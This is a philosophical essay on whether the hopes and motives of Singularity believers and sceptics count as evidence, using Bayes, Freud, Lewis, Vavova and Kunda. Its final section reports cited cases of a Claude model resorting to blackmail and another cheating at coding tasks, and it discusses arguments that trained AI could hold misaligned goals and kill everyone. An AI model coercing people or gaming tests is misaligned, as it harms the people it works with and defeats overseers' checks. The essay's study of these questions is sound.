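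The comparison makes wishful thinkers look a little too reliable. An eight-ball that picks yes or no at random is right half the time, whatever the questions are, but a wishful thinker says yes to whatever he hopes for, so he is right only as often as such hopes come true. If he hopes that the Singularity will arrive in 2045, upload everybody and bring back the dead, he will very probably be wrong, because so many other things could happen. The forecast is doubtful because it claims so much, not because he hopes for it. If we disregard his hope, the claim is as probable as it was before anybody wished for it, and a very specific claim may not be probable at all.

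### Freud's illusions

Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, held a view consistent with Yudkowsky's main point. In *The future of an illusion*, Freud (1928) argued that religious ideas fulfil the oldest and strongest wishes of mankind, and he therefore called them illusions. But he distinguished illusions from errors. He called a belief an illusion if a wish plays a large part in why people hold it, whether or not it is true.

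His examples make the difference clear. Aristotle believed that vermin develop out of dung, which was an error but, since no wish lay behind it, not an illusion. Columbus was under an illusion when he thought he had found a new sea route to India, and he was also wrong. A poor girl who expects a prince to come for her has an illusion as well, yet Freud points out that this has occasionally happened. He found it hard to think of other illusions that had come true, and settled on the alchemists' hope of turning metals into gold, which the chemists of his day no longer considered impossible. (Physicists have since done it, in amounts far too small to be worth the trouble.)

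Summaries can easily lose this distinction. A curator writing in the Library of Congress' *Future of an Illusion* reports that Freud thought religious ideas were "fundamentally disconnected from reality", which many readers would take to mean false. Freud himself held that most of them can be neither proved nor refuted. He also said that his arguments against the truth of religion did not need psychoanalysis, since others had made them long before. Horgan's doubts about the neural code likewise do not depend on his psychological claims.

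Freud did think the wish was a reason for suspicion. A kind creator, a moral order and a life after death would be very nice, he wrote, but it is "very odd that this is all just as we should wish it ourselves". This is an argument from coincidence, and it has some force. The universe was not arranged to suit us, so when a forecast satisfies a long list of our preferences, we should ask whether those preferences shaped it. Kurzweil's forecast satisfies a long list, including a date he might live to see, whereas I. J. Good's argument contains no such list.

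### Lewis and Bulverism

C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian apologist, thought that followers of Freud routinely concluded that a belief was false because people wished it were true. *C. S. Lewis on Freud and Marx* (Lindsley, 2002) quotes a conversation from Lewis's *The Pilgrim's Regress* between the hero, John, who longs to reach an island, and a character called Sigismund Enlightenment. Sigismund tells John not to try to escape, because there is "nowhere to escape to". When John asks how he knows that the island doesn't exist, Sigismund asks in reply whether John very much wishes it did. The exchange is unfair to Freud, who defined an illusion carefully, but it closely resembles the argument that the Singularity must be a fantasy because it is escapist.

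In an essay of the 1940s, Lewis named this habit "Bulverism", after an imaginary man called Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concludes that he doesn't need to refute anybody. He can assume that his opponent is wrong and explain how he came to be so silly. Lewis held that explaining the source of someone's error should wait until you have proved that there is an error.

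He defends the rule with an example about money. Suppose he does his accounts and concludes that he has a large bank balance, and you suspect him of wishful thinking. You can find out whether he is right only by checking the sum yourself, not by examining his state of mind. His psychology matters only if the arithmetic is wrong, when it may help to explain the mistake. Nor can you assume that whatever he would like to be true is false, because no universe could contradict everyone's wishes on every point.

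Lewis also stated the premise that some people will be escapist either way, more than seventy years before the interview with Horgan. He wrote that people's improper motives for believing Christianity and for disbelieving it "would remain just as they are" whether or not it was true, which is equivalent to giving those motives a likelihood ratio of 1.

### Whether the premises hold

The choice between a cascade and a fizzle covers every possibility only because Yudkowsky counts everything short of a cascade as a fizzle. If AI made research five times faster, the speed then leveled off, and the economy changed beyond recognition over the next thirty years, few people living through it would call it a fizzle. The premise still holds, since we can't use psychology to settle which of three outcomes will happen any more than which of two. But how fast a rise must be to count as an explosion is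 partly a matter of definition, so it can't be fully settled by facts about algorithms.

Yudkowsky's premise that the outcome depends on algorithms is only a conditional claim. He says that if you built an AI at a certain level, and it really tried to improve itself, something would happen that nobody's hopes could alter. That is right, but a forecast that an intelligence explosion will actually happen requires more, because someone has to pay for the AI, find the computers to run it on and decide to let it try. Beliefs and motives affect whether people do these things. An investor who longs to be rescued from death, for example, may fund a laboratory that a calmer investor would not. The psychology of believers can therefore be useful evidence about whether anyone will make the attempt, but not about whether it would succeed.

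Horgan's practical complaint, that the Singularity distracts people from war and climate change, depends partly on the same facts. Yudkowsky concedes that in some conceivable worlds there is no intelligence explosion, his institute's work was never needed, and its money would have been better spent on mosquito nets. In other conceivable worlds, people save children from malaria and a badly designed AI then kills those children. Whether the institute is a distraction depends a good deal on how probable each of these worlds is, and knowing its staff's motives doesn't help much in estimating those probabilities.

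Yudkowsky's premise that *some* people will be escapist whatever the facts is almost impossible to deny, but it is rather weak. Horgan makes a broader charge, suggesting that escapism is why people in general believe in the Singularity. It is less obvious that escapists would make up nearly all the believers whatever the facts. If the evidence for an intelligence explosion were good, we might expect it to persuade a fair number of people who had no wish to believe in one. A critic who showed that it had persuaded hardly any such people would have evidence against an explosion, with a likelihood ratio some way below 1. No one has shown this, and it would be hard to show because many believers expect to die in the explosion.

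The premise about strong evidence is Bayes's theorem, and it is sound. But it supports only the conclusion that motives are weak evidence, since a shift from 50% to 48.6% is small but not zero. Yudkowsky began by saying that psychoanalysis *never* works. He should have made only the weaker claim, which was enough to answer Horgan.

Yudkowsky had been more careful eight years earlier, in *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008). His example there is the chemist August Kekulé, who first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. Chemists have since gathered so much experimental evidence for the ring that the dream no longer matters. When the evidence is less clear-cut, Yudkowsky says, people do need to consider where an idea came from, and to distrust those with suspect motives who can't offer arguments independent of their own authority. He still warns against expecting good information about a technical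 question from "sagely psychoanalyzing" the people involved, and he gives priority to technical arguments where they exist.

By Yudkowsky's own account, there was not even a graph of progress towards strong self-improvement in 2016, so the intelligence explosion was not like benzene. By his earlier standard, motives therefore deserved some attention, though they came second to the technical arguments on both sides.

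### What the argument leaves open

Even if all his premises are granted, Yudkowsky has shown only that believers' motives do not refute the claim, not that anyone is justified in believing it. Freud imagined a reader asking why, if nobody can refute religion, he shouldn't go on believing in it. "Ignorance is ignorance," Freud replied, and no right to believe anything follows from it. Lewis, arguing from the opposite side, similarly conceded that a belief is worthless if causes alone account for it and the believer has no reasons. If Horgan could show that this was true of everyone who expects an intelligence explosion, the claim might still be true, but nobody would be justified in being confident of it.

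Horgan's charge of pseudoscience therefore still needs an answer. Yudkowsky calls the outcome an empirical fact, and it is one in the sense that something would actually happen if the AI tried to improve itself, but that does not mean anyone can check it now. Whether anything lives in the ocean under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa is also an empirical question. It has a definite answer that does not depend on anyone's hopes, but a person who claims to be sure of it today does not have the evidence to justify that certainty.

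Anyone with the accounts can check Lewis's bank balance in an afternoon. In 2016 there was no comparable way to check predictions about an AI that could do its makers' work, and Lewis's example obscures this difference. Yudkowsky acknowledged this ignorance and said that it should make people's estimates wide. Yet he also told Horgan that the worry about AI was unlikely to turn out to be needless. That confidence is only as justified as his evidence about AI, the peeks through the closet door, because neither the goblins nor the weakness of psychoanalysis as a method supports it.

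### The same protection for sceptics

Believers in the Singularity often say that people who doubt it are in denial, or can't bear to think that ordinary life might end. The same calculation applies to this argument. Suppose there is a 95% chance of finding complacent sceptics whether or not an intelligence explosion is coming. Finding one is then no evidence that it is coming. People were complacent before the financial crisis of 2008, but also about many crises that never happened.

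Lewis called Bulverism "a truly democratic game" because everybody can play it. If someone says that the comfortable parson had every reason to promise poor workers a reward in heaven, Lewis can answer that modern man has every reason to hope no judgement awaits him. Neither remark helps show whether Christianity is true. In the same way, Horgan can say that Yudkowsky wants to be rescued, and Yudkowsky can say that Horgan wants everything to stay as it is, but neither would learn anything about algorithms from the exchange.

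Yudkowsky did say something close to this. Besides telling Horgan that he was arguing against a sense of "eternal normality", he called the world without an intelligence explosion, or with an easily controlled one, "a fond dream". He had already given technical reasons for thinking that self-improvement would not fizzle, so he kept to Lewis's order and argued that the sceptics were wrong before suggesting a motive for their error. But that suggestion depends entirely on the technical reasons. A sceptic who thinks that improvements to AI will get harder to find is making a claim about algorithms, and the only way to answer him is to find out whether improvements do get harder to find.

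## When a believer's motives do count as evidence

Most people can't follow the technical work needed to find out whether improvements to AI get harder to find. A teacher who wonders whether to expect an intelligence explosion in her pupils' lifetimes has to rely on people who say they have examined the evidence, and it matters a good deal whether they were hoping to find that one is coming. Yudkowsky was right when he told John Horgan that motives are poor evidence about algorithms. But the teacher wants to know how far to trust an expert's word, and motives bear on that directly.

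Everyone is in the teacher's position about most things. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, points out that most of what we believe comes from other people's word, and that we often reject what they tell us because we think they are biased. Someone who changed their mind about climate change after listening to a group of researchers may change it back on learning that industry funds them. Ballantyne also reports that the philosopher Hilary Putnam kept his political views despite the disagreement of his colleague Robert Nozick, partly because he thought non-rational forces were swaying Nozick's judgement. Putnam could at least have argued the politics out with Nozick, but the teacher can't argue the Singularity out with a computer scientist.

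### What an expert's word is worth

Suppose the teacher starts by giving the claim a 20% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. She asks an expert who has no preference about the answer. He would say yes with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, so a yes from him has a likelihood ratio of 4. If he says yes, her odds become even, or 50%.

Suppose instead that the expert wants the claim to be true, and says yes with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.8 if it is false. The ratio is only 1.125, so his yes raises her probability from 20% to about 22%. His answer is weak evidence because he would probably have said yes even if the claim were false. He need not be lying, and when the claim is true he is slightly more likely to say so than the first expert was.

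If she first took him for the indifferent expert, she will have moved from 20% to 50%, and on learning what he wanted she should drop to 22%. This 28-point drop only corrects her earlier overestimate, and it leaves her slightly above where she began. Critics who expose a believer's motives often treat such a drop as evidence against the claim. But her estimate should fall below 20% only if the expert is more likely to say yes when the claim is false than when it is true, and wishing for something doesn't normally have that effect on people.

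Her 20% may itself come from earlier testimony. Suppose she would have been at 6% if she had never read a certain enthusiast's book, and she rose to 20% because she assumed its author didn't care whether the claim was true. If he too wanted it to be true, she should have started at just under 7%. Learning about his motive can therefore take her far below 20% without any evidence against the claim. I suspect this is why exposing motives can seem so damaging to the case for the Singularity in particular, since many readers learned nearly everything they know about it from enthusiasts.

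It would take a yes from twelve hopeful experts, each judging independently, to move her as far as a yes from one indifferent expert. A hopeful expert's denial is also worth less than people tend to assume. On these figures, his no would take her from 20% to 11%, while the indifferent expert's no would take her to 6%. This is because the hopeful expert is a worse judge. He says no twice as often when the claim is false as when it is true, while the indifferent expert says no four times as often. The hopeful expert's denial would be worth more if he said no only when the evidence was overwhelming.

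These probabilities are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If a hopeful expert would say yes with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and only 0.3 if it were false, his yes would raise her estimate to 43%, not far below where the indifferent expert's yes took it. So she needs to know roughly how much an expert's motive affects what he says, not just that he has one.

### Learning why you believe something

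Philosophers have mostly studied this problem from the believer's side. In 1961 G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic statements, which are true by meaning alone ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic statements, which depend on how the world is. Those who studied at Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed Cohen, because having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

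Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, uses his case to ask when such a discovery should change what a person believes. She calls an influence irrelevant if it has affected a belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. The death of Ray Kurzweil's father, for example, is irrelevant to what algorithms can do. A debunking argument concludes from such an influence that the belief is unjustified, not that it is false. Like Horgan's argument from wishing, it depends on the premise that the believer has no good reasons independent of the influence.

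Merely having a cause does not discredit a belief. *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”* quotes a newspaper headline about a woman who thinks she believes in God when it is "just a chemical reaction" in her brain. Her belief that seven is a prime number presumably also involves a chemical reaction. To discredit a belief, a critic has to show that its cause would have produced it whether or not it was true.

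Some philosophers think that discoveries like Cohen's should never change anyone's mind. Ronald Dworkin thought that if you have good reasons for a belief, you can "count it as a piece of luck" that your upbringing led you to it. Vavova replies that someone who learns that a hypnotist made him believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should obviously start to doubt it, even though what the hypnotist did has no bearing on which city is the capital. Dworkin was willing to accept the odd consequences of his view, but I doubt many people would be.

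Others appeal to permissivism, the view that the same evidence can sometimes support more than one rational conclusion. Jurors can disagree about a verdict, and scientists about what killed the dinosaurs, without anyone being irrational. On this view, two sensible people could look at the same AI research and put the chance of an intelligence explosion at 5% and 40%, and neither need worry that a different upbringing would have led them to the other's estimate. Permissivism may well be right, but it doesn't excuse people who break their own standards, for example by accepting a blog post that supports their view while demanding peer review for one that opposes it.

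In a 2010 paper, "You Just Believe That Because…", Roger White argued that if anything about Cohen's case should trouble him, it is that clever people at Harvard disagree with him. Vavova replies that the worry can remain even when nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone into the same belief, their agreement would not be reassuring. The same goes for a laboratory where every colleague expects an intelligence explosion and holds shares in the company.

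The remaining reply is that irrelevant influences lie behind every belief we have, so if they were enough to discredit a belief, we could believe nothing. Vavova answers with a thought experiment. You watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, find overwhelming evidence that it works, and get your grandmother a puppy. Then the experimenters write to say that subliminal cues in the video made half the participants misread the data, and that they can't tell you which half you were in. You can't reasonably answer that pet therapy does work, so you must have been in the half that read the data correctly. But the experimenter can keep trusting her own reading, because although somebody might have primed her too, she has no reason to think that anyone did.

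Vavova's principle is that you must revise a belief to the extent that you have good *independent* reason to think you are mistaken about it. To judge this independently, you set aside the belief and the arguments for it. The principle does not lead to general scepticism, because it doesn't require you to prove in advance that you are reliable, which nobody could do.

By this test, the objection "you would like it to be true" shows only that most AI researchers could be biased, like anyone else, which puts them in the experimenter's position. To put them in the participant's position, a critic needs evidence like the email, such as evidence that people who share their hopes read the same data differently from people who don't. Horgan had no such evidence about believers in general, although Kurzweil's own account of his motives comes closer to it than most.

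The principle is stricter than it looks for a researcher who does receive such an email. Yudkowsky advises going back to the algorithms, but the researcher's reading of the algorithms is what is in doubt, so he can't show it was unbiased by rereading his own notes and finding them as convincing as before. A colleague with different hopes could read them for him. The researcher also can't learn from the principle how far to change his belief, or even in which direction, because that depends on how the influence worked. For example, a person who has worried for years about wishful thinking may already have overcorrected.

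### How a wish gets into a careful argument

Hypnosis and subliminal cues are crude influences. People who expect an intelligence explosion often write long, technical and scrupulous papers, so it is fair to ask how a wish could influence their reasoning.

The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the standard answer in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She reviewed a large body of experiments and argued that people who want to reach a conclusion try to construct a justification that would persuade a "dispassionate observer", and accept the conclusion only if they succeed. The bias enters when they search their memories for facts and rules that would help, because they don't notice that they would have found different ones if they had wanted a different conclusion.

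In one set of experiments, researchers led some people to think that introversion was desirable and others to think that extraversion was. The first group recalled more times when they had behaved like introverts, and recalled them faster. But wanting to have a trait changed people's answers only as far as their memories allowed. In a related study, extraverts still rated themselves as much more extraverted than introverts did, whatever the researchers had told them.

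Kunda concludes that a wish can bias an impression only when there is enough information to build a case from. In several experiments, people who expected to interact with someone rated that person as more likeable. But in one study, men who expected to date a woman knew little about her beyond her preferences in things like food and colours, and the prospect of the date made no such difference. It is easy to reach the conclusion one would like about the future of AI, because there are benchmarks, chip prices, brain sizes and the whole history of technology to draw on, and for most of the subject's history very few results would have forced anyone to give up their view.

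Motives can influence which evidence a person chooses. Yudkowsky told Horgan he did not expect AI self-improvement to fizzle out because chess programs had not run into diminishing returns when they passed the human level, humans did not need exponentially bigger brains than chimpanzees, and nerve fibres carry signals at about a millionth of the speed of light. These points are some evidence for his view, but a person hoping for the opposite answer could have cited drug research, where the cost of finding each new medicine rose for decades. The chess result doesn't show whether improving an AI is more like improving a chess program or finding a drug, so the conclusion depends heavily on which comparison a person picks.

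An experiment on a well-known puzzle shows people choosing a statistical rule in this way. Participants are told that a witness saw a green cab in a hit-and-run accident, how reliable the witness is, and how common green cabs are. People usually ignore this last figure, the base rate. When asked to answer as the green company's lawyer, they used it, and gave much lower estimates of the chance that the cab was green if green cabs were rare. (Kunda notes that the experiment did not rule out that the "lawyers" were just thinking harder.) Using the base rate is correct, but it becomes a problem when people use it only if it helps their case, as when a believer in the Singularity recalls how many exponential trends have kept going and a sceptic recalls how many prophets have been wrong.

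Motives also affect when a researcher stops checking. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski held that people with different goals "freeze" the same search at different points. A researcher who hopes for an intelligence explosion will look for a mistake if his first calculation shows progress fizzling out, but will write up the result if it shows an explosion. His work may be honest and the mistakes he finds may be real, but mistakes that favor an explosion go uncorrected.

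People also look harder at evidence they dislike. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two studies with different methods, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it didn't. Each side found methodological faults in the study that contradicted its view, and ended up more convinced of that view. Some of this may have been reasonable, because people with good grounds for a view have reason to doubt a study that contradicts it. But after reading just one study, before the researchers supplied any criticisms of it, both sides moved towards its conclusion.

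In an August 2025 letter to Cade Metz, a journalist who was writing a book about the community around Yudkowsky, the programmer and blogger Zack Davis wrote that if you are selective about which arguments you inspect, "every flaw you learn how to detect makes you that much stupider". On this view, clever people are in more danger of misleading themselves than dull ones, whether they believe in the Singularity or criticize the idea.

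A motive can distort what the public hears even when each person reasons fairly, because forecasts of paradise or extinction spread further than forecasts that not much will happen for twenty years. Michael Vassar, who once ran the institute that became MIRI, told Metz that the market for apocalyptic warnings was growing faster than the credit people get for predicting correctly. Davis also mentions a 2019 essay in which Jessica Taylor, formerly of MIRI, argues that people have an incentive to invent reasons for believing in near-term AGI because this makes their own projects look important. This charge is more serious because it concerns how people reason, but an incentive alone doesn't establish it.

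Finally, somebody who thinks that AI will soon level off is unlikely to take a job at a company trying to build superintelligence, or to join a forum about it. So when insiders agree, some of them already agreed before they joined. How much this should worry the teacher depends on what drew them. Davis thinks it was mostly the arguments. He points out that Kurzweil's books fit the comparison with religion far better than Yudkowsky's essays do, yet Yudkowsky ended up with a community, because people comfortable with science and technology found his writing credible. If people had joined out of a yearning for transcendence, Kurzweil should have been the one to attract a community. This seems to me a good point, though Davis was one of the people who joined and would presumably prefer this explanation.

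Taking more care may not correct for a believer's motives. Kunda found good evidence that people who expect to justify their judgements reason more thoroughly and make fewer errors, provided they know this before they see the evidence. But she suspected that when people also want a particular answer, thoroughness might make the bias worse, because they find more material to justify that answer. Nobody had tested this properly when she wrote, but the possibility is a reason not to treat a report's length or number of footnotes as a sign of impartiality.

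### When readers can inspect the evidence

A believer's motives matter less to someone who can examine the argument directly. In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), Yudkowsky explained why with the example of a garden sprinkler. The sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and while it is on, the path has a 90% chance of being slippery. If you know only that it is night, the chance of a slippery path is 9%. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, and learning that it is also night doesn't change it. Night affects the path only through the sprinkler, so knowing whether the sprinkler is on "screens off" knowing whether it is night.

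He thought that expertise works in the same way. The truth of a claim tends to produce good arguments for it, and good arguments tend to convince experts. Before you have heard the arguments, an expert's belief is a sign that they exist. Once you know them in full, his belief adds almost nothing:

P(true | argument, expert believes it) = P(true | argument)

A famous geologist who makes an assertion about rocks deserves more trust than a teenage delinquent who makes the same one. But if both present the same complete technical case, and the references check out, they deserve almost equal trust.

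The principle should apply to motives too, because they affect how reliable an expert's word is. If a proof is valid, it does not matter that its author wanted the theorem to be true, or that his employer's share price rose when he announced it. This is Yudkowsky's best answer to Horgan, better than the one he gave in 2016, because it explains when psychology stops mattering and what has to happen first.

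Readers can set aside an author's motives only if they can follow the argument and have all of it. An argument they can't follow amounts to "impressive noises", as Yudkowsky put it. He accepted that readers never quite have the whole argument in practice, since an expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that nobody has mentioned, and some steps call for intuitions that take thirty years to acquire. Commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, the economist Robin Hanson added that full technical cases are rare, and that the arguments people present are often a small part of what convinced them. Much later, another reader remarked that popular cranks do well because their audiences wrongly believe they are able to judge. A layman who thinks the argument lets him ignore the author's motives may only have been persuaded by a good speaker.

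The early case for a sudden intelligence explosion, or "fast takeoff", shows how missing arguments can mislead readers. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that in the early and mid-2000s it would have been unreasonable to be very confident of a fast takeoff, because its advocates had not yet dealt with many of the possible arguments for a slow one. When other people later published some of those arguments, a number of readers became much more sympathetic to a slow takeoff. A reader in 2005 could have checked every published argument, found no mistake, and still come away too confident. This doesn't prove that anyone was biased, since one would expect gaps when very few people were working on the question. But the reader could not have found the gap by inspecting the published arguments, so it was still reasonable to ask who had chosen what to write about.

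Judgement calls cause a similar difficulty even when nothing is missing. Suppose an argument for an intelligence explosion has ten steps, each resting on a figure that nobody knows exactly, and the author makes the evidence at every step look 15% stronger than an impartial judge would. No single step would look wrong, because reasonable people often disagree by more than that. But 1.15 to the tenth power is about 4, so the shading alone would move the teacher from 20% to 50%, as far as the indifferent expert's yes would, with no evidence to justify the change.

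The more an argument depends on estimates, the more the author's motive still counts as evidence after you have inspected the argument. If a computer has checked a proof line by line, the motive hardly matters. It matters somewhat for a measurement with published data, since somebody chose what to measure. It matters much more for a forecast of when AI research will run without people, and when a company says how fast its unreleased models are improving, an outsider has little to go on except the company's word. In the middle cases, the motive mainly helps show where to look. If you know which answer the author wanted, you know which way the figures are likely to be biased, and you can substitute your own and see whether the conclusion still holds.

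### What sceptics would like to be true

People also have reasons to want an intelligence explosion not to happen, and Kunda's review applies equally to those reasons. In one of her own studies, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of it were less convinced than women who drank little. There was no such difference among men, or among women when the article described the risk as minor. The people who were more doubtful were those with something serious to lose. Someone who has spent thirty years mastering a profession that superhuman AI would make pointless has more to lose than a coffee drinker, and on most accounts an intelligence explosion would also put everyone's life at risk.

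Reputation is another motive. In experiments on cognitive dissonance, people who have freely done something with foreseeable bad results tend to change their attitudes afterwards, apparently to avoid concluding that they were foolish. A scientist who has joked about the Singularity for twenty years and an author who predicted it for 2045 would both risk embarrassment by changing their minds. Horgan made his name with *The End of Science* (1996), which argued that the age of great discoveries was largely over, so an intelligence explosion would be awkward for him.

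Dislike of the believers may be the most common motive for doubt. Yudkowsky told Horgan that seeing escapists among the believers might make a person want to "disaffiliate" from the belief. That is an irrelevant influence in Vavova's sense, since disliking the people who hold an idea doesn't make the idea less likely to be true. Sceptics may also fail to notice that they are making an argument. When Metz answered a case for taking AGI seriously with the words "That's an argument", Davis took him to mean that the case required a leap of faith while doubt rested on hard facts. But the view that this trend may stop, as others sometimes do, is also a forecast under uncertainty, and it depends on judgments about how often trends stop and which ones to count.

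I don't think the motives on the two sides are equal. In 2026, far more money depends on people believing in rapid AI progress than on their doubting it, and the companies with the most at stake also hold much of the evidence. The teacher has good reason to discount their statements more than a sceptical professor's. But she should discount the professor's statements in the same way, by asking how likely he would be to make them if he were wrong.

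Suppose he wants the claim to be false, and says "no" with probability 0.9 if it is false and 0.8 if it is true. If she took him for an indifferent expert, his "no" would lower her confidence in the claim from 20% to 6%. When she learns what he wanted, she should go back up to about 18%. Her confidence has tripled, although nobody has given her any evidence that an intelligence explosion is coming. If she then hears a "yes" from the hopeful expert, the two answers cancel exactly and she returns to 20%.

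## Whether the claim can be shown false

Each expert has given the teacher only his opinion, so the two cancel out. She needs evidence about AI itself to have a good reason to move away from 20%. When John Horgan called the Singularity pseudoscientific, he implied that believers had no such evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered that the outcome is an empirical fact. Whether that meets Horgan's charge depends on what "empirical" means, and people use the word in at least four senses.

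### Four senses of "empirical"

In the least demanding sense, a question is one of fact if facts about the world determine its answer, whatever anyone thinks. Whether an intelligence explosion will happen is a question of fact in this sense, but so is whether Julius Caesar sneezed on the morning he crossed the Rubicon, which nobody will ever be able to check.

People also call a claim empirical if they could recognise that it had come true, as they presumably could if AI went from slightly better than its makers to vastly better within a year. They may instead mean that the claim has a deadline and fails if nothing has happened by then, or that people can test it today because the world would already look observably different if it were false. Yudkowsky's argument against psychoanalysis required only the least demanding sense of "empirical". A charge of pseudoscience is usually that a claim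 lacks a deadline or a present-day test.

A forecaster's choice of words decides what could confirm or refute the forecast:

| Forecast | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| An explosion will happen some day | An explosion, whenever it comes | Nothing, however long people wait |
| An explosion will never happen | Nothing, however long people wait | An explosion |
| An explosion will happen by the end of 2045 | An explosion by then | No explosion by then |
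| An explosion will happen within two years of the full automation of AI research | An explosion within those two years | Full automation, then two years without an explosion |

The claim that the Singularity will happen some day can't be shown false, because however long people have waited, it could still happen later. Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability famous as the mark of a scientific claim, noticed that this is true of any statement that says only that something exists somewhere or at some time. The claim that the Singularity will never happen could be shown false as soon as next year, but no amount of waiting can prove it true.

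The forecast about automated research is the most useful of the four for testing I. J. Good's argument. Its two years are counted from when AI takes over the research, so the forecaster doesn't also have to guess when that will happen. But if laboratories never fully automate their research, the test never begins, and if ten people at a company still choose which experiments to run, someone can say it hasn't begun yet. The two-year period is also only an example. A forecaster who expects the loop to take five years is making a different claim, which two years without the predicted result would weaken but not refute.

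Careful defenders have often made claims that are harder to show false. In *The Singularity*, his reply to 26 commentaries on an earlier paper, the philosopher David Chalmers breaks the argument for superintelligence into steps that each hold "absent defeaters", which include catastrophes, resource shortages, and a decision not to build any successors. The qualification is reasonable, since someone who predicts that a ball will roll downhill doesn't have to rule out a passer-by catching it. But a defender could describe almost anything that stopped an intelligence explosion as a shortage of something, so he would need to list the defeaters in advance for failure to count against him. Chalmers's time frame is also loose, with human-level AI within centuries and each later step within decades. He told his critics that he was counting on the centuries to make his premises more plausible. They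 do, but they also mean that the forecast can't be shown false within the lifetime of anyone who heard it.

### When the date moves

Other believers have given dates. Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello (2012), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, list several: Good expected it by 2000, Yudkowsky, writing in 1996, expected it in 2021, and Ray Kurzweil expected it in 2030. Good's date and Yudkowsky's have passed. (Kurzweil's later date of 2045 looks like a postponement but probably isn't one, because he meant it for a bigger event than machines matching people.)

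A missed date refutes only the forecast that contained it, but it should still lower confidence in the general claim somewhat. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that an intelligence explosion will happen eventually, and gives it an even chance of coming within twenty years if it comes at all. If twenty years pass without one, half of her 90 points are ruled out. That leaves 45 points for a later explosion and the 10 she gave to "never", so she should now be about 82% sure (45 out of 55).

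She may still reasonably say it is about twenty years off. A radioactive atom that has lasted a long time is likewise no nearer to decaying than it was at the start. But if she has been saying "twenty years away" for sixty years, only 11.25 of her 90 points remain against the same 10, and her confidence should have fallen to 53%. She can't keep moving the date and stay at 90% unless she has found new evidence for the claim.

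Postponing a predicted date can be ordinary learning from evidence, as when a weather forecaster changes the expected time of rain from afternoon to evening because the front has slowed. It is suspicious when people who predict the Singularity move the date but stay just as confident. News about AI should also sometimes bring an honest forecaster's date nearer.

Vague wording, like postponement, can protect a forecast from being shown false. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.* quotes Vernor Vinge's 1993 forecast that within thirty years people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence", and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The thirty years ended in 2023, but someone defending the forecast could say that the means existed by then and engineers just hadn't put them together, which would be hard to disprove.

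Yudkowsky stopped giving dates. By 2016 he held that nobody could know whether the threshold for strong self-improvement was near or far. This reflected what people knew more accurately than his earlier date of 2021, but it also meant that the passing of a particular year could no longer prove him wrong.

### When the definition moves

A forecaster can also keep the date and change what has to happen by then. A forecast of AGI by 2030 could fail if AGI means a system that matches people at most economically valuable work, but not if the forecaster is free to decide in 2029 that it means a system that passes certain exams or earns a certain amount of money. When Sam Altman said in July 2026 that we were in the singularity, journalists had to supply their own definitions, which differed.

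Sceptics tend to move definitions the other way, by deciding that whatever a machine has just done never required much intelligence. Plebe and Perconti (2012) offer a respectable version of this in *The Slowdown Hypothesis*. They argue that early AI researchers worked with a simplified picture of intelligence, much as Galileo worked with an imaginary frictionless slope, and that progress looked fast because the picture left so much out. Later researchers put back emotion, social understanding and the body, and each problem they solved raised new ones. In a simulation where a new line of research branches off every five or eight years, the gap between machines and full intelligence stays at about the same value for a century.

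This argument has some merit. Many people once thought that only a generally intelligent machine could beat the world chess champion, and when Deep Blue did it in 1997, they learned that chess doesn't require general intelligence. But if people add a new requirement for intelligence whenever a machine meets an old one, no machine can ever meet them all, and the prediction of a slowdown becomes as hard to prove false as the prediction that an intelligence explosion will come some day.

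Plebe and Perconti also made a claim that can be checked. They recognised that Good's loop might need only one item on the list, the ability to design algorithms, and wrote that no artificial system had shown it even at an early stage. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system built on language models, found new algorithms for multiplying certain matrices. This is far short of an intelligence explosion, but it is an example of the ability they had looked for and failed to find.

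Before the result is in, a forecaster can guard against shifting definitions by writing down what would count as the forecast coming true. If she later thinks of a better definition, she can report how the forecast did under both.

### The charge of theology

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu attack the book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They complain that its forecasts can't be shown false. All three co-founded Mechanize, an AI company, so they have an obvious interest in the answer, and they begin by noting that their critics think their work will destroy the world. But they set out their whole argument, so readers can judge it without trusting them.

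They dispute the book's claim that present training methods will produce misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with ours. Someone could reject that claim and still expect an intelligence explosion, or accept it and expect superintelligence to arrive gradually over fifty years. But their complaint also applies to the explosion, since both claims are about machines that nobody has built.

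Barnett and colleagues ask that a theory of how training shapes an AI's goals make predictions about existing systems, not only about a future superintelligence. They call a theory that makes none "functionally unfalsifiable". In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares do cite behavior in current systems as signs of alien drives, including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail, another that cheated at coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all thoroughly human.

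They also object to how Yudkowsky and Soares treat good behaviour. The book holds that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its goals, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. The essay replies that, by the same reasoning, a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office may be planning to poison everyone. It concludes that the book is closer to theology than to science, because the book reasons at length about ultrapowerful beings that don't exist, explains itself in parables, and offers only alignment or extinction at the end. The three authors wouldn't call belief in a flat Earth theological, because that belief at least starts from something people have observed.

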